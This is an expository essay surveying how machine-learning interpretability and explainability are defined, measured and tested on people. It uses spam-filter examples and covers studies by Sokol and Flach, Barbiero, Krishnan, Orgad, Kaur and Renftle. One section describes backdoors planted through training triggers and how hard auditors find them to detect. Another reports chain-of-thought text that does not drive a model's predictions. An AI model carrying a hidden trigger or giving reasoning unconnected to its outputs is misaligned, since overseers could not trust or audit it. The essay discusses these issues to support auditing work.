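- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part, and researchers compute a formal proxy, such as the number of leaves in a tree.

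The levels identify the kind of evidence someone has, but they don't specify what to measure. The tree scores badly if the proxy is the number of leaves, which is 1,000, but well if it is the number of tests per email, which is ten. Volunteers can settle which number matters, but only after someone decides whether to ask them about one email or about the filter's general behaviour.

Murdoch and colleagues (2019) proposed three criteria instead of a single property. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, summarise them as the accuracy of the model's predictions, the accuracy of the explanation as a description of the model, and relevance, meaning insight "for a particular audience into a chosen problem". For the thousand-leaf tree, only relevance is in dispute, because anyone can measure the accuracy of its predictions and the tree describes itself perfectly.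 The ten tests are relevant to a charity that asks about one newsletter, but much less relevant to a regulator who wants to know what the filter does to charities in general.

Sokol and Flach found seventeen common terms in this area, including "intelligibility", "comprehensibility" and "explicability", which researchers often use interchangeably. Many definitions were circular, such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it". Their own definition is unusually easy to apply to the tree:

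$$\text{explainability} = \text{reasoning}(\text{transparency} \mid \text{background knowledge})$$

The formula is shorthand and can't be used to compute a number. In words, explainability is the process by which someone comes to understand transparent information by reasoning about it with what they already know. A drawing of a shallow decision tree is transparent, and it can be explainable if the reader knows how to follow the branches and what the attributes mean. As the tree gets deeper, the drawing becomes less explainable because many readers can no longer reason about it.

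But Sokol and Flach think an algorithm can do some of the reasoning for the recipient. It could search the thousand-leaf tree for a neighbouring leaf with the opposite label and output, "The filter would have accepted this email without the link." The tree is then explainable to that recipient. The regulator could reply that this explains only one email, and the definition can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't specify what the recipient has to understand.

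Sokol and Flach propose checking understanding by questioning people about the system, as teachers examine pupils. This would catch mistakes that a definition based on the model alone would miss. They cite a finding by Bell and colleagues (2022) that drawings of decision trees can mislead people without technical training, who assume that the attribute at the top is the most important. A recipient could make this mistake even with the five-node tree, which everyone else in the dispute treats as the easy case.

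### Explanation without understanding

In *What is Interpretability?* (2020), the philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher think that machine-learning researchers have neglected almost a century of work on scientific explanation. They define "explainable" using four established accounts of explanation, all of which apply to neural networks.

The oldest of the four accounts is the deductive-nomological one, in which explaining a fact means deducing it from premises that include at least one law. To explain why a network labelled an email as spam, an engineer would list the numbers that represent the email, all the weights and connections, and the rule that a score above 0.50 means "spam", then derive the label by arithmetic. An inductive-statistical explanation shows that an outcome was probable. Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain the accuracy of a network that classifies the density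 of breast tissue. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms, and its classifications later agreed with those of radiologists in 90% of cases in a clinic. The training procedure and the data make that success probable. Of the other two accounts, one explains an output by tracing the causal processes behind it, and the other by describing the parts of a mechanism and what each part does.

Their main claim is that added complexity never makes something less explainable. Suppose that a conclusion $x$ follows from a law $L$ and some observations $E$. If one replaces $L$ with many detailed laws that together imply it, then $x$ still follows:

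$$\text{if } L, E \vdash x \text{ and } L_1, \dots, L_n \vdash L, \text{ then } L_1, \dots, L_n, E \vdash x$$

The deduction is longer and harder to read, but it is still a deduction. They make similar arguments for the other three accounts and conclude that a complex network is as explainable as a simple model, so there is no trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Complexity does reduce understanding, which also depends on the person. In their view, understanding something requires having an explanation of it, but people often have explanations they don't understand.

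Interpretation is what closes this gap. Erasmus and colleagues define it as something one does to an explanation in order to produce another, more understandable explanation. There are several ways to do this. One can explain less: an explanation is local relative to another if the facts it explains are a subset of the facts that the other explains. For example, a network that computes $|x|$ needs only the simpler rule "return $x$" if one cares solely about positive inputs. One can also approximate a network $f$ with a simpler function $g$ that keeps

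$$\int \bigl(f(x) - g(x)\bigr)^2 \, dx$$

small. LIME does both, since it fits a simple formula to a network near one email. A third way is to express the same function in a more familiar form, such as a tree. This may not help, because people can understand a statement in one language and not its exact translation in another. Trees that closely imitate useful networks also tend to be very large.

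Some philosophers object that an account that no one in its audience can follow is not an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reply that separating explanation from understanding shows where the difficulty lies. The separation is helpful, but it makes "explainable" useless for choosing between filters, because the five-node tree, the thousand-leaf tree and a network with ten billion operations are all explainable in this sense.

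Erasmus and colleagues' definition relies on the word "interpretable" alone to distinguish cases, which is not enough. If engineers build a thousand-leaf decision tree to imitate a neural network, the tree is a successful interpretation only if someone finds it more understandable than the network. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can assess an interpretation without first choosing which features of an explanation produce understanding, and they leave that choice to other theories. They still think the definition is worth having, whereas Krishnan rejects the search for one.

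### Interpretability as symmetry

Two papers from 2026 try to define interpretability mathematically. One, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, January 2026), uses symmetries, which are transformations that leave some property unchanged. For example, replacing $x$ with $-x$ leaves $|x|$ unchanged. The paper proposes that a model is interpretable for a given user if it satisfies four conditions.

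1. **Inference equivariance:** the user can predict the model's outputs. Translating an email into the user's terms and then predicting the label gives the same result as running the model and then translating its label.
2. **Information invariance:** the model can work from a much smaller summary of the input that keeps everything relevant to the output.
3. **Concept-closure invariance:** the model's concepts mean the same as the user's. "Black" can become "noir" in translation because both words apply to the same objects, but it cannot become "un".
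4. **Structural invariance:** the model belongs to a class of functions that the user can reason about.

The second condition is needed because nobody could check the first one by brute force. An image of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. That is far too many to check, though it is not more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, as Barbiero and colleagues claim. If a spam filter's output depends only on whether the sender is in the address book and whether the email contains "prize", a user has four combinations to check.

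The fourth condition makes the verdict depend on the user, and one of their examples shows how. Take a model with two yes-or-no inputs that gives one score when exactly one of them is present and another score otherwise:

$$s(x_1, x_2) = \alpha(x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2) + \beta$$

A student who can only think in linear formulas cannot represent this model. For any linear formula, $s(0,0) + s(1,1)$ equals $s(0,1) + s(1,0)$. For this model, the first sum is $2\beta$ and the second is $2\alpha + 2\beta$, so they are equal only if $\alpha = 0$, in which case the inputs make no difference. A researcher who can also use the term $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ can represent the model exactly by giving that term the weight $-2\alpha$. The same model is therefore interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

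Under these conditions, Barbiero and colleagues reject feature attribution because it works with the original inputs and does not guarantee a smaller summary. They reject decision trees that test individual pixels because a pixel is not a concept people use. They also reject sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic used to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet, because the computation that connects the features to the output can have any form.

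In June, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, offered a general recipe for such definitions and worked it out for users with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. It has three symmetries. The model's concepts must rise and fall when the user's do, so if an enlarged apple is bigger for the user, it must also be bigger for the model. Changes to the input that leave every shared concept alone must leave the output alone. Finally, the output must depend on the concepts through a function that the user can handle. For a user who can handle linear functions, this means that averaging the values on either side of a point must give the value at that point:

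$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(f(c + \delta) + f(c - \delta)\bigr) = f(c)$$

The function $f(c) = c$ passes, but $f(c) = c^2$ fails because the average is $c^2 + \delta^2$.

This precision makes new measurements possible. For a single concept and a single output, the measure for the second symmetry reduces to $1 - \cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the change in input that raises the concept fastest and the change that raises the output fastest. The measure is 0 if the two directions coincide and 1 if they are at right angles. Barbiero and colleagues applied the general version to chain-of-thought explanations, the reasoning steps that a language model writes alongside its answer. For Qwen2.5, they found values consistently above 0.8 and concluded that the predictions were largely independent of the written reasoning. To test the first symmetry, they asked two models that process images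 and text which of two pictures was redder. The answer sometimes changed when they swapped the order of the pictures.

The verdicts on familiar models are harder to accept. Barbiero and colleagues credit linear models, decision trees, LIME and SHAP with none of the three symmetries, because these methods merely assume that their inputs are concepts the user shares. That criticism is fair for a tree that tests pixels, but it is strange for the five-node tree, whose inputs are the word "prize" and the user's address book. The five-node tree could satisfy all three symmetries, though decision trees in general are not guaranteed to. A reader who looked up "decision tree" in their comparison would get the wrong answer about this one.

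The thousand-leaf tree remains undecided for another reason. A decision tree is piecewise constant, which means that its output changes only at the boundaries between regions. Barbiero and colleagues include such functions among those a user might handle, provided that the user fixes the boundaries. Their equation holds for three regions or a thousand. They say elsewhere that no human could process a rule with a thousand conditions, but the equation sets no limit, so someone has to add one. The January paper also takes the user's abilities as given, although the vendor and the regulator disagree about those abilities.

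Barbiero and colleagues also claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design. Their evidence comes from small language models that predict each word from 623 concepts. A model limited to the concepts had more than ten times the perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of an ordinary model. Adding a residual, a second component that can use any information in the text, closed most of the gap. They say their best design satisfies the second symmetry because engineers can switch the residual off and recover the concept-only model. But with the residual off, perplexity is about as high as in the model limited to concepts, and with it on, the output can change when no concept has changed, which the second symmetry forbids. The experiment shows that an accurate model can contain an interpretable one, which is a weaker result than removing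 the trade-off.

### Definitions with a question inside

Zhong's General Framework for Generating Explanations (GFGE), from October 2026, contains seven definitions, two general and five for parts of an AI system. Zhong defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account that makes that thing understandable. The definitions for parts of a system are more specific. A model is interpretable to the degree that an observer can understand the mechanisms "relevant to a question", and a result is explainable if one can construct an account of it "for a specified question and audience".

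Zhong also divides a question into its type (such as why, why-not, what-if or how-to), its target, the alternative being considered and any constraints on the answer. A separate record for each claim in an explanation lists the claim's source, its assumptions and where it stops applying. With these records, an analyst could see that a search had found a change that would get an email accepted, but that nobody had checked whether the sender could make that change. The counterfactual would then be correct but would not answer the sender's how-to question.

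These definitions come closest to settling the dispute about the thousand-leaf tree. If the question is "Why did this email go to spam?" and the audience is its sender, the ten tests provide an account. If a regulator asks how the filter treats charities in general, the tree needs further analysis. The vendor and the regulator can accept both verdicts, since each concerns a different question. Their agreement comes mostly from specifying the question, though, and they could have reached it without the word "explainable". Zhong presents the general definitions as working definitions, not scales of measurement, and leaves it to separate studies to test whether anyone understood the account.

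### A further meaning, or a sharper one

Critics can object that every new definition adds another meaning to words that already had too many, and the definitions above support this objection. Rudin calls a simple imitation of a black box an explanation, while Erasmus and colleagues call it an interpretation and say that the black box was explainable all along. The conditions for interpretability also changed between two papers with the same lead author. The January paper makes the user's ability to predict the output a separate condition, and the June paper does not. A customer who reads in 2026 that a filter is "interpretable" has more possible meanings to consider than one who read it in 2016.

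Defenders of a precise definition reply that sciences often begin with a vague word and sharpen it. People disagreed about whether a room was hot before they had thermometers, and biologists improved the word "fish" by excluding whales. Barbiero and colleagues cite precedents from mathematics and physics, such as Felix Klein's reorganisation of geometry around the transformations that leave geometric properties unchanged. They also dispute the claim that interpretability depends too much on the user to have a universal definition. They argue that a mathematical definition can include the user as a variable, so that "interpretable for this person" has an exact meaning even if "interpretable" alone does not.

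This is a good answer to the claim that precision is impossible, and the new measurements support it. It is useful to know that a model's judgement of redness depends on the order of two pictures, whatever one calls the property. But temperature replaced "hot" in physics because people with different thermometers could agree on a reading, and because physical laws used those readings to predict other things. No definition of interpretability has reached that status yet. Two people who apply the symmetries to the same filter will agree only if they have first agreed on the user's concepts and on how much the user can handle.

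Barbiero and colleagues accept that different starting assumptions will produce different theories of interpretability, and compare this to changing Euclid's postulates. The comparison is apt, but it is a better argument for stating the assumptions behind each claim than for adopting a single definition. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in Euclidean geometry and to less in hyperbolic geometry, so a mathematician who states the sum also has to say which geometry she means.

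## The case for judging explanations by their purpose

A precise definition of interpretability has to specify what a person must understand, and about which part of a model. Some researchers start instead with what someone wants to do, and judge an explanation by whether it helps her do it. If a charity wants to get its newsletter past a spam filter, and a list of the filter's word weights doesn't help, the list is a bad explanation by this standard, even if everyone agrees to call the filter "interpretable".

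### Krishnan's argument

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued for this change of focus in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She challenges the widespread belief that machine learning has a "black box problem" and that researchers must solve it by making models interpretable. The related terms "explainability" and "transparency" have the same problems, and Pedeferri (2021) groups them with "interpretability" in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*.

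She first argues that "interpretable" has no clear meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical property, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree, captures it.

She then discusses three purposes for which people want interpretability. The first is justification, as when a company wants good grounds for relying on its filter. The second is detecting discrimination, and the third is reconciling conflicting judgements, as when a doctor's diagnosis differs from a model's.

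We can state all of these goals without mentioning interpretability, and we may be able to reach them without interpreting anything. The company can run the filter on 10,000 new emails and count the mistakes. A court can compare a model's error rates for black and white defendants. A hospital can order another test, or check whether the doctor or the model has been right more often about similar patients. Krishnan concludes that people who demand interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem, and so overlook others.

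Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, applies a similar approach to medicine. He considers a model's opacity a problem insofar as it hinders two purposes: making sure the model works beyond the data it learned from, and helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. He compares explainable AI with two alternatives, building interpretable models and reliabilism (roughly, the view that a good track record is reason enough to rely on a model).

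Krishnan's point about purpose would hold even if researchers agreed on a definition of interpretability. If they all accepted Barbiero and colleagues' symmetries, a hospital would still have to ask what it gains from a model that satisfies them, and whether a clinical trial would serve its patients better.

### Ends that may require looking inside

Counting errors works only if the test cases reveal the errors that matter. Error counts would have missed the danger in the pneumonia model that Lipton describes, but a doctor who could read the model would have noticed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. She could also have discovered this without reading the model, by adding asthma to a few patients' records and comparing the predictions, but only if she had thought to test asthma.

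Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues relied on this advantage when they designed a study of apartment prices for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Their model was a linear formula that added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they could see that it would overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. They say this kind of analysis would have been harder with a black box.

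Backdoors are a harder case. A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone plants during training and that only a trigger activates. For example, a filter might accept any email that contains a particular string of twelve characters. Testing the filter on ordinary mail won't reveal this rule, because ordinary mail does not contain the string. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, doubt that auditors can rule out backdoors by testing a model from outside. They also think that nobody can fully establish an AI system's goals without examining how it works.

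Looking inside models has so far been only a partial remedy. Orgad and colleagues report on a 2024 competition in which people using tools inspired by interpretability research detected 49% of the backdoors in image classifiers, significantly more than with older attribution methods. Orgad and colleagues concede that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is largely unsolved, even for models whose parameters are public.

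Krishnan can accept all of this. If auditors have to inspect a model's components to find backdoors, then inspection serves a purpose they can name, and "find the backdoors" is a clearer instruction than "make it interpretable". The examples count against the stronger claim that testing a model from the outside is always enough.

### Actionable interpretability

Orgad and colleagues cite Krishnan among the critics who see little practical effect from interpretability research. Orgad and colleagues want to keep the research but change how people evaluate it. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions toward goals outside interpretability research, where an action is a decision people would not have made without the insight.

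That last condition is demanding. If an engineer would have removed some mislabelled training emails anyway, a score that points to them has made no difference. To find out whether the scores make a difference, someone has to compare engineers with and without them.

Actionability comes in degrees, which Orgad and colleagues measure along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely researchers specify the action, and validation is how much evidence they have that it works. Suppose that researchers find a component in a spam filter that responds to raffles. If they write that this "could inform work on fairness", they score low on both. If they recommend halving the component's activity for mail from registered charities, the proposal is concrete but untested. If they make the change and report that the filter now blocks 4% of charity newsletters instead of 12%, and catches as much fraud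 as before, they score high on both. (The figures are invented.)

Orgad and colleagues do not require every project to meet that standard. Engineers can now edit individual facts in a language model, using methods that grew out of earlier research that recommended no particular action and only studied where such models store information. Orgad and colleagues also acknowledge David Bau's argument for curiosity-driven research, which is that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful.

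Their checklist for researchers has six steps.

1. Identify a specific problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
2. Decide who will use the findings, such as developers, doctors or policymakers.
3. Say which decisions or changes the findings make possible.
4. Where possible, carry out the proposed action and measure its effects.
5. Use realistic data and large models.
6. Judge success by practical results: whether the method beats standard alternatives, works in other settings, leaves the model's other abilities intact and gives its audience useful explanations.

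Researchers can test Krishnan's question experimentally by comparing interpretability methods with standard alternatives. Often they compare these methods only with each other, which doesn't show whether an ordinary technique would do better. Wu and colleagues made the wider comparison in 2025 and found that prompting a language model or training it further often changed its behaviour more effectively than interpretability methods did.

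Orgad and colleagues cite reviews from a workshop on actionable interpretability at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning as evidence that the field has a problem. For 21.8% of the submitted papers, at least one reviewer objected that the work was not actionable enough. This figure is hard to generalise, because a single reviewer's objection was enough to count a paper. The researchers had also chosen to submit to a workshop on this subject, so the share could well be higher elsewhere.

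### Whether explanations help people

Supporters of interpretable models usually promise that these models will help people do something better, and experiments can test that promise. The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2024 and mostly concern small models that predict prices or incomes. We can learn more from them about how people use explanations than about today's largest systems.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran four experiments with 3,800 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. People recruited online estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation of the model differed. The model used either two inputs or eight, and participants either saw its formula or did not.

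In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, but they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-input model as a black box. Following it more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were.

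Near the end they saw the apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, produced the same results. In both experiments, people who saw the full eight-input formula did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices.

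The third experiment had 1,000 participants, who estimated every price before they saw the model. To measure how far the model then moved them, the researchers calculated the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the first estimate, $m$ the model's prediction and $u_2$ the final estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. The two-input formula again had no significant advantage over the eight-input black box. But this time seeing the formula did not make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

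In the fourth experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the model's formula corrected the model less than people who didn't when there was no warning, but the two groups did not differ significantly when there was one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked how unusual the apartment was.

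The study covered only one simple kind of model and people without special training, so it does not establish how well doctors or judges would do. But it shows that "interpretable" covers benefits that do not always occur together. Seeing the model's formula helped participants predict its output but made them worse at noticing the model's mistakes, even though the researchers had found those mistakes by reading the same formula.

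Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, focused on one purpose, predicting what a model will do. They call a model simulatable if a person can predict its outputs for new inputs. Lipton's definition is stricter because it also requires the person to work through the model's calculations. Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 students and collected 2,166 answers. The students predicted the outputs of neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative, or classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

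Students predicted the model's outputs first without explanations and then with them, so the change in accuracy measured what the explanations added. Half of the outputs were wrong, so a student could not succeed by working out the correct answer and assuming the model had given it.

Only two results were statistically clear. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71% without explanations. On film reviews it added one point, which could easily be chance. The other clear result came from a prototype model, which classifies an input by its similarity to examples it has learned. Its explanations raised accuracy by 9.5 points when students predicted the output for an altered version of an input they had seen.

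Even these gains are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for LIME runs from about 2 to 20 points, and the one for the prototype model from about 1 to 18. Hase and Bansal also made 20 comparisons of this kind, so on average about one would look significant even if no method helped. Because the samples were small, some of the methods that seemed useless may also have helped a little.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system had reached its output, but higher ratings did not predict more correct answers. A company that chose its explanation method by asking customers which one they liked would therefore have little reason to expect those customers to understand the filter better.

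Specialists also have trouble with explanations. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave each of 11 data scientists a dataset with six planted problems and one of two common tools. One tool displayed a readable model, and the other used SHAP to explain a black box. Participants found an average of 2.5 problems. For instance, the researchers had replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, which produced a spike in the chart of age against income. One participant noticed the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

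A survey of 197 people with experience in machine learning suggests one reason. Kaur and colleagues asked them what the score on each chart represented. At most 5.6% gave an accurate description, and about half did not understand the charts at all. The researchers showed some respondents charts with the input names swapped, so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These respondents had less confidence in the model than people who saw the real charts, but rated it just as ready for use.

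Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, followed this with a preregistered experiment in which 119 practitioners each answered five multiple-choice questions about similar income data and a model trained on it.

| Group | Participants | Average minutes on the questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interpretability tool | 25 | 19.7 | 59% |
| Charts from a readable model | 24 | 3.9 | 44% |
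| Charts from SHAP | 25 | 4.6 | 42% |
| Interactive tool with a readable model | 22 | 3.3 | 41% |
| Interactive tool with SHAP | 23 | 4.6 | 42% |

The scores with tools are even worse than they look, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%. The practitioners tended to choose wrong answers that looked obvious from the charts, rather than guessing.

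The group without a tool could also get explanations by writing their own code, and they were given hints about some of the methods. So the experiment mainly compares people who had to produce their own explanations with people who received them ready-made. It is good evidence that ready-made charts encourage hasty answers, but weaker evidence that explanations in themselves do harm.

More recent work has not overturned these results. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Spillner and colleagues as evidence that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance. For *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and found that experience changes how they use interpretability tools. The novices used them out of curiosity, while the experts were more cautious and cared about efficiency. This may matter for the earlier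 experiments, because a chart that misleads a novice could still be useful to someone who distrusts it.

Such studies are no longer rare. Kaur and colleagues cite a review that found more than 100 peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to 2021 in which researchers tested AI outputs and explanations on people making decisions. But this count does not measure the share of new explanation methods that researchers test this way.

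Testing explanations on people is slow, so some researchers now ask a language model to predict another model's outputs from an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns in its subtitle that these simulators "can bypass explanations". If the simulator can predict the output from the input alone, a correct prediction is no evidence that the explanation helped. Hase and Bansal's first round without explanations guards against the same mistake in tests on people.

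### What a purpose leaves open

An explanation can serve its purpose without giving someone the information they need about the model. The warning in the fourth apartment experiment helped people correct the model's mistakes, but it described only the apartment. Krishnan could welcome it as another means to the same end. But a regulator who wants to know whether a bank's model uses race needs a true explanation, and she can't establish that an explanation is true by showing that it helps loan officers make better decisions.

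Two explanations can also have the same purpose but contain different information. Anchor, one of the methods that Hase and Bansal tested, gives a condition under which the model will very probably repeat its output. For one film review that the network judged positive, the condition was that the review contained "bittersweet". Students then had to predict the output for a version in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet". Anchor's condition applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it did not cover whether replacing that word would change the output.

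"Debugging" is even vaguer. The data scientists in *Gamut* (Hohman, Head and colleagues, 2019) had different reasons for interpreting models and tailored explanations to particular audiences. Orgad and colleagues account for this by listing the kind of output each audience needs. But their entry for engineers debugging a deployed system is "explanations for model errors", which could mean word weights, an old training email or a faulty component.

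Finding the problems that Kaur and colleagues planted in 2020 is all debugging, yet no single chart would reveal every one. The chart of age against income shows the spike at 38, but not that "Federal Employee" and "Federal Worker" are two names for one category, which only one of the 11 participants found. An engineer has to be more specific than "debugging" to choose the right chart. If she asks whether the model treats people aged 38 differently from people aged 37 or 39, she knows which chart to open and what to look for.

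## The case for stating which question a method answers

An engineer with a specific question about a model can pick the right chart without first deciding whether the chart makes the model "interpretable". *What do algorithms explain?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2024) recommends describing explanation methods in general by the questions they can answer. It also makes the narrower claim that current methods answer only one question, or questions that reduce to it. The recommendation is sound, but the narrower claim was doubtful when the paper was published, and newer methods have made it more doubtful.

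### From explainability to trust

Many papers implicitly justify explanation methods with the same argument. A model lacks explainability, a method supplies it, and people then trust the model. Renftle and colleagues say that nobody proposes this argument explicitly but that much of the literature implies it, and they reconstruct it in four steps. In these steps, "users" means whoever runs the model, such as a mail provider.

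1. Users can explain a model's predictions if and only if the model is explainable for them.
2. The goal of explaining is to generate trust among the people whom the resulting decisions affect.
3. Users can generate this trust if and only if those people accept the explanation as a justification for the decisions.
4. If they accept it as a justification, the explanation generates trust.

One difficulty is that "explainable" has no agreed meaning, so nobody can check whether a method has made a model explainable. Renftle and colleagues point out that "interpretable" or "explicable" could replace the word throughout, and an argument that works equally well with any of the three can't depend on what one of them means.

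Explainability is also not enough for trust, because people can understand an explanation and still reject it as a justification. Suppose an email provider truthfully explains that its filter blocks all mail from domains less than 30 days old. A newly founded charity would understand this and might well think it unfair.

Explainability is not necessary for trust either. People also trust a system because of its past performance or the reputation of whoever promotes it, contrary to the "only if" in the third step. Someone whose filter has misfiled two emails in ten years has a decent reason to rely on it, whether or not anyone can explain it. Past performance is a limited reason, though, because a filter with a backdoor would also have a good record until someone used the trigger.

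Renftle and colleagues object to inferring that a model meets a goal such as trust because it has a certain property. Their objection would apply even if everyone agreed on a definition. It therefore differs from Krishnan's criticism, which concerns the meaning of the words, and from Lipton's, which divides them into narrower senses.

Not all the works they quote make the full argument. Gilpin and colleagues come closest, saying that people need explainability to trust black-box methods. Molnar says only that an explanation makes trust easier, and Erasmus and colleagues discuss the link to trust without committing themselves to it. In the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, which Renftle and colleagues cite for the goal of trust, Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) say that any explainable model should inspire trust but that a trustworthy model need not be explainable.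 The four steps are best read as a composite of what many people assume, though few of them would defend every step.

### Alice's seven questions

Renftle and colleagues start from the person who wants to understand a model. In their thought experiment, Alice, a curious email user with no special knowledge of computer science or philosophy, sees that a spam filter has classified one of her emails as spam. They list seven questions she might ask, which they found by reasoning about her situation rather than by surveying users. They consider the list comprehensive but not exhaustive.

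| Alice's question | What an answer needs |
|---|---|
| Why did the filter classify this email as spam? | An account of how engineers produced the filter, including the data they collected and the type of function they chose |
| How does the filter distinguish spam from other mail? | The attributes it uses, and the function that turns them into a label |
| What distinguishes "spam" from "not spam" in the training data? | Simple rules that separate the emails with one label from those with the other |
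| How does the filter work? | The whole training procedure, in mathematics or pseudo-code |
| Does it work like another filter that she has used? | A comparison of the two functions, or a single email on which they disagree |
| Why does its label differ from her own opinion? | The attributes that Alice relies on, those that the filter relies on, and how each uses them |
| What distinguishes spam from normal email? | A definition of spam that people accept |

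The question about the training data and the question about spam itself sound alike, but their answers can differ. If the people who labelled the training emails marked every raffle newsletter as spam, a rule about raffles correctly describes the labels. That doesn't settle whether raffle newsletters are spam, and if recipients disagree, there may be no universal answer.

Some of the other answers also have limits. Alice may not know her own reasons well enough to compare them with the filter's. Very many rules, or even infinitely many, may separate the two labels in the training data, so a practical answer is a small, varied selection of simple ones.

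Renftle and colleagues then eliminate the questions until one is left.

They first exclude the question about spam itself, because explanation methods explain models, and what counts as spam does not depend on any model. They then exclude the questions of why the filter classified this email as spam and how the filter works. Answering either requires knowing how engineers created the filter, whereas someone can compute a feature attribution without that knowledge.

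They dismiss the two comparisons as trivial. Complex models with millions of parameters rarely work the same way, so the other filter almost certainly works differently. Alice will also judge mail differently from a neural network, so it is no surprise if they disagree.

The remaining questions are about the training data and about how the filter distinguishes spam from other mail. One can answer the first by training simple models on the labelled emails, as people did long before anyone spoke of explainable AI. One can also answer it by deriving simple rules from a complex filter, which Renftle and colleagues regard as the same task as answering the second question.

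Renftle and colleagues generalise the remaining question beyond spam and call it the core question: how can one represent a model as a simple function that uses interpreted attributes? They see an advantage in leaving out the words "trust" and "fairness", because policymakers who hear them come to expect more from explanation methods than the methods can deliver.

### Approximation

A good answer to the core question has to be simple and still describe the model accurately. Renftle and colleagues use the term "approximation challenge" for finding a simpler function that imitates the model.

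In an invented example, a neural network sorts 10,000 emails and blocks 1,000. The word "money" occurs in 1,000 emails, of which the network blocks 800. The simplest surrogate model is the rule "spam if the email contains 'money'". It agrees with the network on those 800 emails and on the 8,800 accepted emails that lack the word, so its fidelity is 96%.

Suppose 150 of the 200 accepted emails about money came from people in the recipient's address book, and the network never blocks anyone in it. Adding "unless the sender is in the address book" to the rule raises its fidelity to 97.5%. The remaining 250 disagreements may have dozens of causes, in which case each further exception would lengthen the rule and correct only a few disagreements. At some point a user may prefer the shorter rule.

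The percentages also need a baseline. A rule that never blocks anything agrees with the network on 9,000 of the 10,000 emails, so it has 90% fidelity but explains nothing about which emails the network blocks.

Simplicity is also hard to measure. One can count the steps needed to compute an output, or use a measure specific to one type of model, such as the longest path through a decision tree. A tree that contains 15 tests and applies four of them to each email takes fewer steps per email than a linear formula with eight word weights, but the formula has fewer parts to learn. Renftle and colleagues note that it can be difficult to choose between surrogates of different types without a universal measure of complexity.

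### Translation

The other challenge is to translate the technical attributes a model uses into interpreted ones. Renftle and colleagues use "money" to illustrate how much the difficulty can vary.

In the easiest case, the filter receives each email as a single bit, which is 1 if the email contains "money" and 0 otherwise. The bit is a technical attribute with an obvious translation. In a harder case, the filter uses only the first principal component of a long list of numbers that represents the email. This component may correlate strongly with the presence of "money", but someone has to investigate to find out. In the worst case, the component correlates with nothing that people have a word for, and no translation exists.

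Even a successful translation can be inexact. If the correlation between the component and the word "money" were 0.9, the word would account for 81% (0.9 squared) of the variation in the component. An email without the word could therefore still exceed the filter's threshold, and a recipient who relied on the translation would not understand why.

Whether an attribute needs translating depends partly on the reader. The sender's IP address, a number that identifies a computer on a network, means something to a mail server administrator but little to most recipients. Renftle and colleagues count an attribute as interpreted if there is some context in which a user can understand it. This standard is too generous for Alice's purposes, because it counts an IP address as interpreted even when the person reading a rule about it doesn't know what one is.

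Approximation and translation are separate tasks. A short decision tree that tests principal components, for example, approximates a network without translating anything. Renftle and colleagues therefore disagree with Erasmus and colleagues, who counted approximation as a kind of interpretation.

Many models need both translation and approximation, in that order. A photograph classifier, for example, starts from the colour values of pixels. A simple function of those values will imitate it badly, and an accurate one will be almost as complicated as the classifier. But people describe photographs in terms of objects and shapes. If researchers first find where the classifier represents these, they can approximate how it gets from "whiskers" to "cat" and ignore the computation that detects whiskers. Renftle and colleagues call this combination an open challenge and note that researchers had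 worked less on translation than on approximation.

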